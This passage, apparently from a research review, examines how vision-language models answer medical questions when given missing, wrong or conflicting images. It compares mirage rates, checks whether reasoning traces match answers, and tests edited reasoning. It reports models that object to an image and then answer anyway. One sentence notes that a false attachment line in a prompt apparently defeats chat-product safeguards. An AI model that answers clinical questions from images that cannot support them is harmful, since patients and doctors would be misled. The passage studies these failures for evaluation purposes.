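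Gemma-4-26B handled this best. It declined every question when there was no image and 1,599 questions (86%) when it was shown the cat, usually replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When shown noise, it declined only 840 questions (45%). With the right X-ray, it answered 2,491 of the audit's 2,548 original questions, so its false abstention rate was at most about 2%.

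The other VLMs did worse, in different ways:

- **LLaVA-Med-7B** answered "Yes" to everything, so it kept all its correct answers when the X-ray gave way to noise or the cat.
- **Mistral-Small-4-119B** nearly always answered "No". It kept 87% of its correct answers with noise or the cat and 86% with no image.
- **Qwen3-VL-32B** and **MedGemma-1.5-4B** answered "No" whenever they answered a question about the noise or the cat. With no image they kept 64% and 42% of their correct answers.

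The high retention figures for the first two models reflect fixed answering habits. The "No" answers from Qwen3-VL and MedGemma are harder to interpret. "No" is literally true of a cat photograph, which shows no fluid around a lung. These models answered "Yes" to some of the real X-rays and never to the cat, so the image affected their answers. But a doctor who received that "No" would take it to mean the patient's chest was clear.

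The audit also swapped each X-ray for one from another patient. Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding in question, and 22% to 26% when it had the same label. Their answers therefore depended partly on the X-ray they received, which is not an error if the only problem with the X-ray is that it belongs to another patient.

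### One question with four images

Ahmed and colleagues compared kinds of unsuitable image directly, by showing each question with four different inputs:

- the correct image
- a plain black image
- a wrong image from the same domain
- a wrong image from a different domain.

The ten domains range from chest X-rays and pathology slides to scanned documents and video frames. In the main test, each model gives four replies to each of 1,000 questions, for a total of 4,000. The researchers set out to evaluate a training method, but they also tested ten models as released, and those results are the relevant ones here.

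One question was about bright areas around the aorta on a CT scan. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attributed them to fat when shown a black image, and to air or gas when shown a wrong image from the same domain. It pointed out that the picture contained nothing medical only when shown a photograph of a whiteboard.

GPT-5.5 scored each reply using a short caption of the image the model had received. A reply was not labelled a mirage if it acknowledged the problem or, for a wrong image, described what that image actually showed. A reply that described the subject of the question as though it were visible was always labelled a mirage. The table gives the share of replies labelled as mirages.

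| Model as released | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, different domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.3% | 61.7% | 58.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.8% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.2% | 49.6% | 36.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 88.4% | 65.4% | 57.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 97.6% | 85.7% | 81.4% |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 81.8% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
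| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 47.6% | 55.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 86.1% | 63.3% | 62.4% |

Nine of the ten models did worst on the black image, which a person would most easily recognise as useless. This is partly because the scoring rule lets a model avoid the mirage label by accurately describing a wrong image, and a black image has nothing to describe.

Larger models did better, mainly on black images. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate for black images fell from 73.9% at 7 billion parameters to 36.5% at 72 billion. For wrong images from the same domain it fell only from 37.5% to 30.2%.

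In the liver case, a chest X-ray takes the place of an abdominal CT. This mismatch lies somewhere between a different-domain image and a same-domain one, so testing with either kind doesn't isolate the problem. A different-domain image could be a pathology slide or a travel receipt, while a same-domain image could be a similar scan of another patient.

The measured mirage rate depends heavily on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues also scored the replies with the judge instructions from Asadi's study, which use only the text of the reply and refer to a missing image. That judge often gave no credit to a reply that correctly called the image unrelated. On a separate set of development questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall mirage rate was 74% with this judge, 45% with the judge that had captions, and about 39% according to human reviewers, who labelled a sample of the replies. The table above therefore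 probably overstates the problem somewhat, and text-only judging of wrong-image tests overstates it much more.

### How often a model objects and answers anyway

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to counting how often the failure in the liver study occurs. In an earlier round of the study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model in the liver study, replied to 390 questions with each kind of image. GPT-5.5 recorded separately whether each reply acknowledged a problem with the image and whether it gave a substantive answer.

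Ahmed and colleagues found that when the wrong image came from a different domain, 65.9% of replies acknowledged the problem and 59.5% gave a substantive answer. They do not report how many replies did both, but the share must be between 25.4% and 59.5%, because the two rates add up to 125.4% and the overlap cannot exceed the smaller rate.

| Image shown | Acknowledged a problem | Gave a substantive answer | Did both |
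|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 8.2% | 98.2% | 6.4–8.2% |
| Black image | 34.9% | 75.6% | 10.5–34.9% |
| Wrong image, same domain | 48.7% | 69.5% | 18.2–48.7% |
| Wrong image, different domain | 65.9% | 59.5% | 25.4–59.5% |

Among replies that acknowledged a problem with the image, at least 30% still gave an answer when the image was black, at least 37% when it was a wrong image from the same domain, and at least 39% when it was a wrong image from a different domain. Acknowledgments were four to eight times as common with unsuitable images as with correct ones, so they were not just stock phrases.

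GPT-5.5 labelled 71.8% of the replies to black images as mirages. This includes the 65.1% that did not acknowledge the problem, which counted as mirages automatically. The other 6.7% (26 replies) must have failed more seriously, by acknowledging the problem and still describing the subject of the question as if it were visible. These were about one in five of the 136 replies that acknowledged the black image.

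A reply that notes the wrong image and still answers does not always repeat the error of the liver case. One question in the study asked which film features various planets, but the image was a travel expense report. A model could fairly say that the report doesn't help and then name the film from general knowledge. A substantive answer about a particular patient's scan would be much harder to defend, but the published rates don't separate medical from non-medical questions.

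The judge also assessed the reply as a whole, without separating a reasoning trace from a final answer. The figures come from one small model and depend on GPT-5.5's labels. Even so, the liver case was probably not a rare accident, because when this model objected to an image, it often answered anyway.

### What the prompt and the answer format allow

Asking a model for a brief answer can almost eliminate acknowledgments that an image is wrong or missing. Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and without explanation, giving only the option letter where there were options. On 100 development questions, its mirage rate rose from 46% to 92%, while its accuracy with the correct images fell only from 55% to 50%. A one-letter reply has no room for an objection, so the model may have detected the bad images just as often as before.

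A milder instruction had opposite effects in two studies. Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and most then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. In Ahmed's test, the same wording lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 46% to 34%. The studies used different models, and Asadi's models received no image, while Qwen received black or wrong ones. Telling a model to rely on the image may lead it to assume that there is one, but it may also prompt the model to examine a bad image more closely.

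Asadi and colleagues found that models acknowledged a missing image more often in their public chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that developers use. The difference disappeared when the researchers added a line stating that the message had one attachment. The companies may have added safeguards to their chat products, but a false attachment notice apparently defeats them.

Multiple-choice questions seem to discourage declining. Ahmed and colleagues publish separate results for their ten domains, five of which are entirely or mainly multiple-choice. They also sent the questions without images to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through APIs. Both sets of results split clearly by format, with models declining less often on multiple-choice questions.

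| Format | Mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by domain | Explicit declining with no image, average of five models, by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (five domains) | 55–85% | 0–13% |
| Open or yes-or-no (five domains) | 19–29% | 23–49% |

The ranges don't overlap in either column. The rows differ in subject as well as format, but both include chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate was 29% on open and yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD and 56% on multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA. The figures for the five models are less certain, because GPT-5.5 returned empty replies to 79% of the questions without images, and the researchers did not count those as declining.

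When a multiple-choice question about an unsuitable image has no "cannot tell" option, the model has to ignore the answer format to respond correctly by declining. A program that looks only for an option letter may then mark the reply wrong or discard it. A cleaner test would ask the same questions with and without a "cannot tell" option, and show each version with both suitable and unsuitable images.

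Explicitly allowing a model to decline reduces mirages but greatly increases false abstentions. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when appropriate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on 500 development questions fell from 45% to 7%, while its false abstention rate rose from under 2% to 38%. When they made the model first decide whether the image supported the question, mirages fell below 1%, but it refused 71% of the questions that had the correct image. The prompts made the model much more reluctant to answer in general, which would make it of little use in a clinic.

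### Conflicting images and current frontier models

Most of the models described so far are small or have newer successors. Banerjee and colleagues tested three frontier models from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on pairs of medical images. They took 40 real chest X-rays, each suggesting a particular disease, and generated two photographs for each one. The first photograph showed an outward sign of the same disease. The second showed the same person with a different, usually harmless feature, such as acne in place of chickenpox blisters.

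The models described each photograph alone and then together with the X-ray. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged whether the description of the photograph included a medically significant abnormality that was not there. The table gives the share of photographs with such a false finding.

| Model | Matching photograph alone | Matching photograph with X-ray | Mismatched photograph alone | Mismatched photograph with X-ray |
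|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 2.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 7.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |

When the X-ray was added, false findings on mismatched photographs rose from 25–37.5% to 45–57.5%. The rise was statistically significant for Claude, for GPT-6 and for all three models combined, but not for Gemini alone. Each model's rate is imprecise because there were 40 photographs per condition. For example, the 95% interval for Claude's 45% runs from 29% to 62%.

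The errors tended to support the diagnosis that the X-ray suggested. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark when given only the photograph, but called the same mark bruising when also given an X-ray that suggested an injury.

This experiment tests how models handle conflicting images rather than unsuitable ones. Each image is enough to answer the questions asked about it, and a patient can have both acne and pneumonia. A model should therefore describe each image accurately without forcing both into one diagnosis, and declining would usually be a mistake. The results show that context still changes what strong models report seeing, but they don't measure how often these models would answer a liver question from a chest X-ray. The other experiments described here don't measure this either, because none gave a frontier model an image of the wrong modality.

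One pair of replies does resemble the liver case. A model given only a photograph of painted fingernails wrote that the polish limited its assessment. When also given an X-ray that suggested yellow nail syndrome, a rare disease of the nails and lungs, it described the same nails as discoloured, thickened and excessively curved.

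## Audits that compare the written reasoning with the answer

Researchers can also audit existing replies by checking whether the trace and the answer in each one agree. Unlike wrong-image tests, which record how replies change when the input does, an audit needs no altered images, so it can cover hundreds of thousands of replies. But its results depend on how the auditor decides what a trace concludes, and a common rule would miss the failure in the liver case.

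### How a judge compares a trace with an answer

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, used GPT-5 as an LLM judge. For each reply, the judge worked through three steps:

1. Read the trace and write down the conclusion it reaches, or "None" if it reaches none.
2. Copy the answer from between the answer markers.
3. Compare the two, and write "Yes" if they mean the same thing, "No" if they differ and "None" if either is missing.

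The instructions specify what counts as a match. For example, an option's letter matches its text, which avoids false mismatches, but "orange" and "light orange" count as different. For the test benchmarks, the researchers withheld the correct answer from the judge so that it could not bias the judge's decision.

In one question, the model had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It concluded in its trace that the trailer was closer, but it answered "traffic cone", which was correct. The judge would extract "trailer" from the trace and "traffic cone" from the answer, and write "No".

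The Inconsistency Rate (IR) is the share of valid replies that the judge does not label "Yes":

IR = inconsistent replies / valid replies

A "None" therefore counts as inconsistent, just like a "No".

### How often the two disagree

Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with ordinary RLVR on spatial questions, mathematics or visual puzzles. They collected about 719,000 replies from early, middle and late in training, then tested the finished models on five benchmarks. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. The table shows the IR of the finished models.

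| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial perception) | 17.8% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 74.9% | 16.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 47.0% | 10.8% | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| PuzzleVQA (puzzles) | 100% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 16.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA (puzzles) | 96.6% | 16.5% | 31.5% | 12.5% |

The rates are generally lowest for perception tasks, where the answer can often be read directly from the image, and higher for tasks that need several steps. Many questions about scans resemble the perception tasks, so open contradictions may be fairly uncommon for those questions, but none of these benchmarks is medical.

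Much of the smallest model's 100% on PuzzleVQA probably reflects missing conclusions rather than contradictions. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty traces, and they warn the judge in their puzzle instructions that a trace may never reach a conclusion. Separate rates for "No" and "None" would show how much of the figure comes from missing conclusions.

The MathVision figures need particular caution because the main results give Qwen2.5-VL-7B an IR of 15.8%, while a breakdown of what appears to be the same model's replies puts 60.7% in the inconsistent categories. The two counts may differ in how they treat replies without a readable conclusion or answer.

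When the trace and answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. On PuzzleVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly in 78% of its inconsistent replies and 75% of its consistent ones. Agreement with the trace was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. This fits a model that can answer directly from the image and question, and whose training rewarded only the answer.

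In the liver case, the model's written reasoning showed better judgment than its answer. Every question in these benchmarks has a correct answer, so the audit cannot show whether the reasoning or the answer is more reliable when the model should decline.

### Why the liver reply would pass

The three steps give a perverse result when applied to the two replies about the chest X-ray. The trace of the checkpoint that answered ends with "the liver appears to be normal", so the judge would extract "normal". If the marked answer was also "normal", the label would be "Yes".

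The other checkpoint concluded that it could not say whether the liver was normal. On the test benchmarks, under Cao's instructions, the judge writes "None" when a trace does not commit to one of the listed options. If the options were "yes" and "no", this reply would count as inconsistent, so the audit would fail this checkpoint for keeping its objection and pass the one that dropped it. Adding a "cannot tell" option would let this checkpoint pass, but the one that dropped its objection would still pass too.

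A judge can instead label every step of the trace. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) had a VLM describe the image, split the trace into steps and mark each step as perception or reasoning. The judge then marked each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The researchers compared several judges with two human annotators on replies to 300 questions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect, and considered anything above 0.6 acceptable. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 0.93 for identifying perception steps and 0.69 for judging their faithfulness. Asking it to give reasons for its labels lowered the faithfulness score to 0.65.

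This method would probably flag the liver reply's claim about normal density, because a chest X-ray doesn't support it. It might still miss the central failure, which is that the claim conflicts with the reply's own statement that "A chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail." The judge would not check that statement against the image, because it is medical knowledge, and the method does not compare one step with another.

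### Answers, explanations and confidence in mammography

Few medical audits so far have assessed whether a model's stated reasoning, as well as its answer, can be trusted. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, cite a 2025 study by Moll and colleagues as one of them. That study altered the inputs to chest X-ray models and examined the effect on the models' reasoning.

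Nam and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on breast X-rays. In separate tasks, the models classified breast density and assigned a BI-RADS category, a standard assessment from 0 to 6 that guides the next step, from routine screening to a biopsy. Each model chose an answer, gave every option a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then explained its choice in one sentence.

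Nam's team extracted the category from each explanation with a rule-based program, partly because an LLM judge might itself be incoherent. On 120 explanations, the program agreed with a human annotator 80.8% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed 82.5% of the time. The team excluded explanations with no readable category, whereas Cao's team would have counted them as inconsistent. This removed about a third of Qwen2-VL-7B's replies on BI-RADS.

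On the RSNA dataset, a wrong answer came with an explanation that supported the right category in fewer than 5% of cases, for every model and task. Far more often, the answer and the explanation were both wrong, as in 56% of BI-RADS replies for MedGemma-4B, 83% for Lingshu-7B, 89% for InternVL3-8B and 92% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Nam and colleagues describe these as cases of agreement on a wrong reading, but they count any reply where both are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways.

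The models were also poor at the task. The best one scored 42.4%, while always choosing the most common BI-RADS category would score 59.4%. A model that rarely identifies the right category can only rarely state it in the explanation and then give a different answer.

The models gave the answer first, so the explanation could not have influenced it. The low rate of disagreement shows that the models usually explained the answer they had already given. The comparison is therefore limited evidence about traces written before the answer, which could match it more or less often.

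In one example, matching categories missed a contradiction between a model's description and its answer. The correct category was BI-RADS 0, which means the examination is incomplete and needs more imaging. InternVL chose 0 but described the breast as normal, which corresponds to category 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and chose 1. InternVL's answer is scored as correct, although only MedGemma's answer follows from its description.

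The study also replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a grey image, or removed it. Every question included the option "None of the above", which was the correct choice in these cases. The models' confidence in their chosen answers generally stayed at about 90 to 100. MedGemma, for example, still chose a BI-RADS category with an average confidence of about 95.

The next table shows how often each model chose "None of the above" on RSNA questions. The figures for questions without a valid mammogram are averages over the three conditions.

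| Model | BI-RADS, real image | BI-RADS, no valid image | Density, real image | Density, no valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0% | 75.3% |

Qwen2-VL and InternVL appear to do equally well on BI-RADS questions when there is no valid mammogram, but Qwen2-VL also chose "None of the above" for most real mammograms. On BI-RADS questions from a second collection, EMBED, however, it chose that answer for only 0.7% of real examinations.

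### Scoring the trace when the image is blank

A trace can agree with its answer and still describe things the model could not have seen. In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured trace quality separately from the answer. They broke a reference explanation for each medical question into short claims about the image, general medical knowledge and how the evidence leads to the answer.

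For each of the three groups, a judge measured how many of the claims appeared in the model's trace and what share of those were accurate. A group's score is the product of the two, and the overall trace score is the average of the three group scores. The researchers then repeated the test with blank images.

| Model | Accuracy, real → blank | Trace score, real → blank | Image claims, real → blank |
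|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% → 54.9% | 70.5 → 41.0 | 64.6 → 33.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.7% → 50.4% | 70.9 → 44.2 | 61.9 → 32.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3% → 43.3% | 67.1 → 32.8 | 52.9 → 12.6 |
| OctoMed-7B | 51.2% → 38.6% | 59.8 → 33.2 | 47.4 → 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on OpenMedReason | 78.5% → 58.9% | 77.8 → 54.3 | 65.2 → 38.7 |

The blank-image scores in the last column are calculated from the published percentage changes. Accuracy fell by about a quarter for every model, while trace scores fell by 30% to 51%. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues conclude that models sometimes recover the answer from the text but cannot write a well-grounded trace without the image.

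The remaining scores for image claims are more worrying than the drops. The last model in the table still earned 38.7 points for statements about a blank image, more than half its usual score. Some of those statements may have repeated details from the question, and others were probably good guesses. A trace that correctly called the image blank would have earned nothing for image claims, so this score penalises the right response. It also cannot distinguish that response from a wrong description, because both lower the score.

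### Stable answers that do not need the image

Evaluators sometimes test reliability by rewording a question and checking that the answer stays the same, but a model can pass by ignoring the image. The LLaVA-Med-7B model that Lotfinia and colleagues tested answered "Yes" to every question, so it would presumably have passed.

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combined the rewording test with a test in which they removed the image. They used yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR and PadChest collections. They called a case "Dangerous" if the answer stayed the same under every rewording and also without the image.

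On PadChest, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad changed its answer to only 1.5% of questions when they were reworded. The other 98.5% were all classed as "Dangerous". Its accuracy was 82.6%, but it could have scored almost as well by always answering "yes", which was correct for about 81% of the questions. The "Dangerous" answers also had low entropy (high confidence), so a filter for uncertain answers would let them through.

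Across ten combinations of model and dataset, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of −0.89 between the share of answers that changed under rewording and the share of "Dangerous" cases. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of "Dangerous", because only a stable answer can qualify. The last column below avoids this problem by counting only stable answers.

| Model and dataset | Changed under rewording | "Dangerous", share of all questions | "Dangerous", share of stable answers |
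|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 25.5% | 45% |
| Same, part of the model trained for stability | 20.4% | 58.2% | 73% |
| Same, all layers trained for stability | 4.1% | 78.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% | 65.4% | 94% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 1.5% | 98.5% | 100% |

The pattern still holds for MedGemma. As training made its answers more stable, a growing share of the stable answers stayed the same when the model was given no image.

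As with the image swaps in the liver study, about half the answers to balanced yes-or-no questions would stay the same even if the model read every X-ray perfectly. The original MedGemma's 45% is therefore unremarkable, but the figures of 73% and above are harder to explain that way. Removing the image did shift LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on PadChest, though rarely enough to change the answer.

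### Counting objections and answers together

To measure the failure in the liver case, an auditor needs to label whether each reply states that the image is unsuitable and whether it gives a substantive answer. The invented counts below are for a model given 200 unsuitable images.

| Invented counts | Gives a substantive answer | Declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the image is unsuitable | 45 | 75 | 120 |
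| Does not state this | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 115 | 85 | 200 |

The rate that matters is the share of objections followed by an answer anyway:

45 / (45 + 75) = 37.5%

The model objected 60% of the time and answered 57.5% of the time, but these totals don't show how often it did both. The totals that Ahmed and colleagues published have the same limitation.

The rate can also look good for a bad model. If another model objected to only ten images, declined those ten questions and answered the other 190, its rate would be 0%, even though it handled 95% of the images badly. Audits therefore need to report the rate alongside the share of images the model objected to.

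An auditor should fill in the same table for suitable images, to check that the objections are not stock phrases.

In the invented table, the model answered 87.5% of the time when it did not object and 37.5% of the time when it did. An obvious mismatch could make the model more likely both to object and to decline, so this difference would not show that writing the objection made it decline.

The two columns also need a rule for partial answers. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) argues that a model that lacks information can ask for it, give a conditional answer, or abstain. A reply that comments on the diaphragm but gives no verdict on the liver should count as declining.

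### Models that mention a misleading cue and follow it

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells for a related problem, misleading cues. It asked VLMs simple visual questions, such as the colour of a polygon, and added a mark on the image or a written hint that pointed to a wrong option. The images were suitable, so the right response was to ignore the cue and answer from the picture. The study counted only scenes that a model had answered correctly without cues.

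The main comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 polygon scenes. With a misleading mark alone, the model chose the wrong answer indicated by the mark in 44 scenes (88%) and acknowledged the cue in seven. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, errors rose to 49 (98%) and acknowledgments to 43.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 50 scenes | Misleading mark | Misleading mark and hint |
|---|---|---|
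| Acknowledged a cue and followed it | 4 | 43 |
| Followed it without acknowledgment | 40 | 6 |
| Acknowledged a cue and resisted it | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted it without acknowledgment | 3 | 1 |

An audit that checked only for undisclosed influence would show a large improvement, with silent errors falling from 40 to six, even though the model made five more errors overall. That increase is less certain than the fall in silent errors. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but includes zero once the researchers correct for all 24 comparisons in that part of the study.

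When both cues were present, explanations that mentioned one often left out the other. Of the 49 wrong answers in these cases, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned only the written hint, and only eight explanations mentioned the mark on the image.

Other models followed cues less consistently. The next table covers polygon scenes with both misleading cues. The commercial models ran under different settings, so the rows are not a ranking.

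| Model | Scenes | Acknowledged a cue | Acknowledged and still followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 48 | 24 (50%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 33 | 33 (100%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 28 | 13 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 37 | 20 (54%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34 | 10 | 6 (60%) |

The task also affects how often a model follows a cue it has acknowledged. On photographs with recoloured objects, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the cue in only two of the 40 replies that acknowledged it.

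Asking for more disclosure did not reliably help. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence first and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 matched polygon scenes fell from six to none, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer in 39 scenes.

These rates probably overstate how often models ignore their own objections, because Rahimiakbar and colleagues counted any explicit mention of a cue as an acknowledgment, even if the model treated the cue as good evidence. A model that calls an image unsuitable and then answers from it has contradicted itself, but one that writes "the hint says red" and answers "red" has not.

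### Missing premises in text-only questions

Text-only research has a closer parallel to the liver case. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models mathematics questions that lacked information needed for an answer. They removed a necessary number from each of 582 word problems. For another 300, they paired the story from one problem with the question from another, much as a wrong-image test pairs a question with an unrelated picture. For example, a story about cookies ended with the question of how many pencils someone had.

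The models handled the mismatched questions far better than the ones with a missing number. DeepSeek-R1 withheld an answer or asked for the missing information on 84.3% of the mismatched questions but on only 16.5% of those with a number removed. OpenAI's o1 did so on 99.0% and 55.7%, respectively. If the same holds for images, models should object more readily to a photograph of a cat than to a scan that looks relevant but lacks the necessary detail.

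Fan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often identified the missing premise early but did not commit to that judgment. Their reasoning repeatedly returned to the question and to possible interpretations of what the user meant. DeepSeek-R1, given only the question "What is the value of a?", reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that failure directly in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. An LLM judge recorded whether each reasoning trace identified missing information and whether the final answer abstained. The questions covered mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis.

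| Model, before further training | Trace recognised the gap | Final answer abstained | Answered anyway after recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 60% |

The last column is the text-only equivalent of the 37.5% in the invented table. Gu and colleagues calculated it from the two totals, assuming that every model that abstained had first recognised the gap. They checked 200 abstaining replies by hand, and all of them had recognised it. Both models answered every question that contained enough information, so their objections were not a sign of general caution.

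The mismatch mostly disappeared when the researchers told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, to say so if they did not, and otherwise to answer briefly. The share of questions that the models answered despite recognising that information was missing fell to 7% for the DeepSeek model and 10% for Qwen3, and they still answered about 99% of the complete questions. A similar instruction had made the VLM that Ahmed and colleagues tested refuse most questions that came with the correct image. Deciding whether a picture contains enough information may be harder than spotting a missing number in a text, but the studies used different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that images are the cause.

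## Experiments that edit or cut short the reasoning

A trace can agree with an answer it did not produce, because a model may reach "yes" from the scan and the question alone and then generate reasoning that supports it. Tests of causal faithfulness therefore change the trace, keep everything else fixed and check whether the answer changes.

A changed answer is only weak evidence that the model relied on its stated reasoning, because any disturbance might change the answer. A stronger test is to edit the reasoning so that it implies a particular new answer, then check whether the model gives that answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits of this kind, as does the medical study closest to the liver case.

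### Changing one clinical detail

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, built a test called CoT-Mediate and ran it on two open medical models, LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and MedGemma (4 billion). Each model answered 1,000 VQA-RAD questions. The main results cover the closed questions, which are about half of the total and mostly yes-or-no.

One of LLaVA-Med's traces reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". The example below uses that trace with an invented question and edit:

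1. The question is "Is the heart enlarged?" The model writes the trace and answers "Yes".
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail, so that the heart's outline "appears to be normal". It also records the answer that the edited text implies, which is "No".
3. The model receives the same image and question with the edited trace, and answers again.
4. "No" means that the answer followed the edit. "Yes" means that the answer is decoupled from the trace. Any other reply counts as incoherent.

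An item is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the one the model gives when it receives its original trace in the same way. The test then produces two main rates:

Mediation Faithfulness Score = answers that follow the edit / eligible items

Decoupling Rate = answers that stay the same / eligible items

Bhowal and colleagues gave the model the edited text in two ways. In re-prompting, they put it in the user's message as "Evidence" and told the model to rely on it alone. In prefix-forcing, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally be, and the model generated only the answer.

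| | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible items | 463 | 479 | 388 | 406 |
| Mediation Faithfulness Score | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Decoupling Rate | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |

Prefix-forcing is the more relevant test because it puts the edited trace in the position from which a trace normally influences the answer. In this test, both models followed their edited reasoning in most eligible cases, which is evidence against any general claim that written reasoning has no effect on answers. Rewording the traces without altering a clinical fact changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edits.

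The edited text influenced LLaVA-Med far more when it appeared in the position of the model's own reasoning than when it appeared in a user's message. When Bhowal and colleagues put the text in the prompt under the label "Your own earlier finding", the model adopted the implied answer in only 16.0% of cases.

### Deference and the grey image

A model might follow edited text only because the prompt includes an instruction to rely on the evidence, so Bhowal and colleagues repeated the re-prompting test without that instruction. The share of changed answers changed little for LLaVA-Med (36.3% with the instruction and 38.0% without) but fell from 55.9% to 46.9% for MedGemma. About a sixth of MedGemma's changes under re-prompting therefore depended on the instruction. The instruction does not explain the higher scores under prefix-forcing, which does not include it.

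The researchers also replaced the scan with a plain grey image while keeping the edited evidence. The share of changed answers rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. The real scan had evidently stopped MedGemma from following some of the edits. The prompt required a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", so neither model could object to the grey image.

### Traces that nearly state the answer

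The traces in this study were very short, averaging 10.7 words for LLaVA-Med and 29.5 for MedGemma. In the heart example, the trace nearly restates the answer. A model could follow the edit by repeating the last thing written, without working through any steps.

The most common edits reversed whether a finding was present, which often decides a yes-or-no question directly. With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of these edits and MedGemma 74.3%. For the other edits, the rates were about 55% and 52%.

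With re-prompting, edits that swapped left and right had the least effect on both models. With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med still followed only five of the 29 left-right edits, but MedGemma followed 18 of 38, a higher share than for edits to density or location. Some of the failures to follow an edit may be due to errors in the implied answers, which GPT-4o-mini supplied and no clinician checked.

These results are compatible with the liver case. The text-only checkpoint first wrote that the film gave no detailed view, but it ended its trace by calling the liver normal and answered the same way. If that model also bases its answer on the latest statement in its trace, then the trace did influence the answer, and the model dropped its objection while it was still reasoning.

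### False starts

Zhao and colleagues tested longer traces in five open models, all built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions were about simple visual facts, such as where an object is or how many objects there are. The researchers began each trace with a false statement and let the model continue.

In one case, the question was where some yellow apples were, and the supplied opening placed them at the top of the picture. The model SpaceR continued the false reasoning and concluded that the apples were at the top. It then correctly answered "bottom right", so the trace had no visible effect on that answer.

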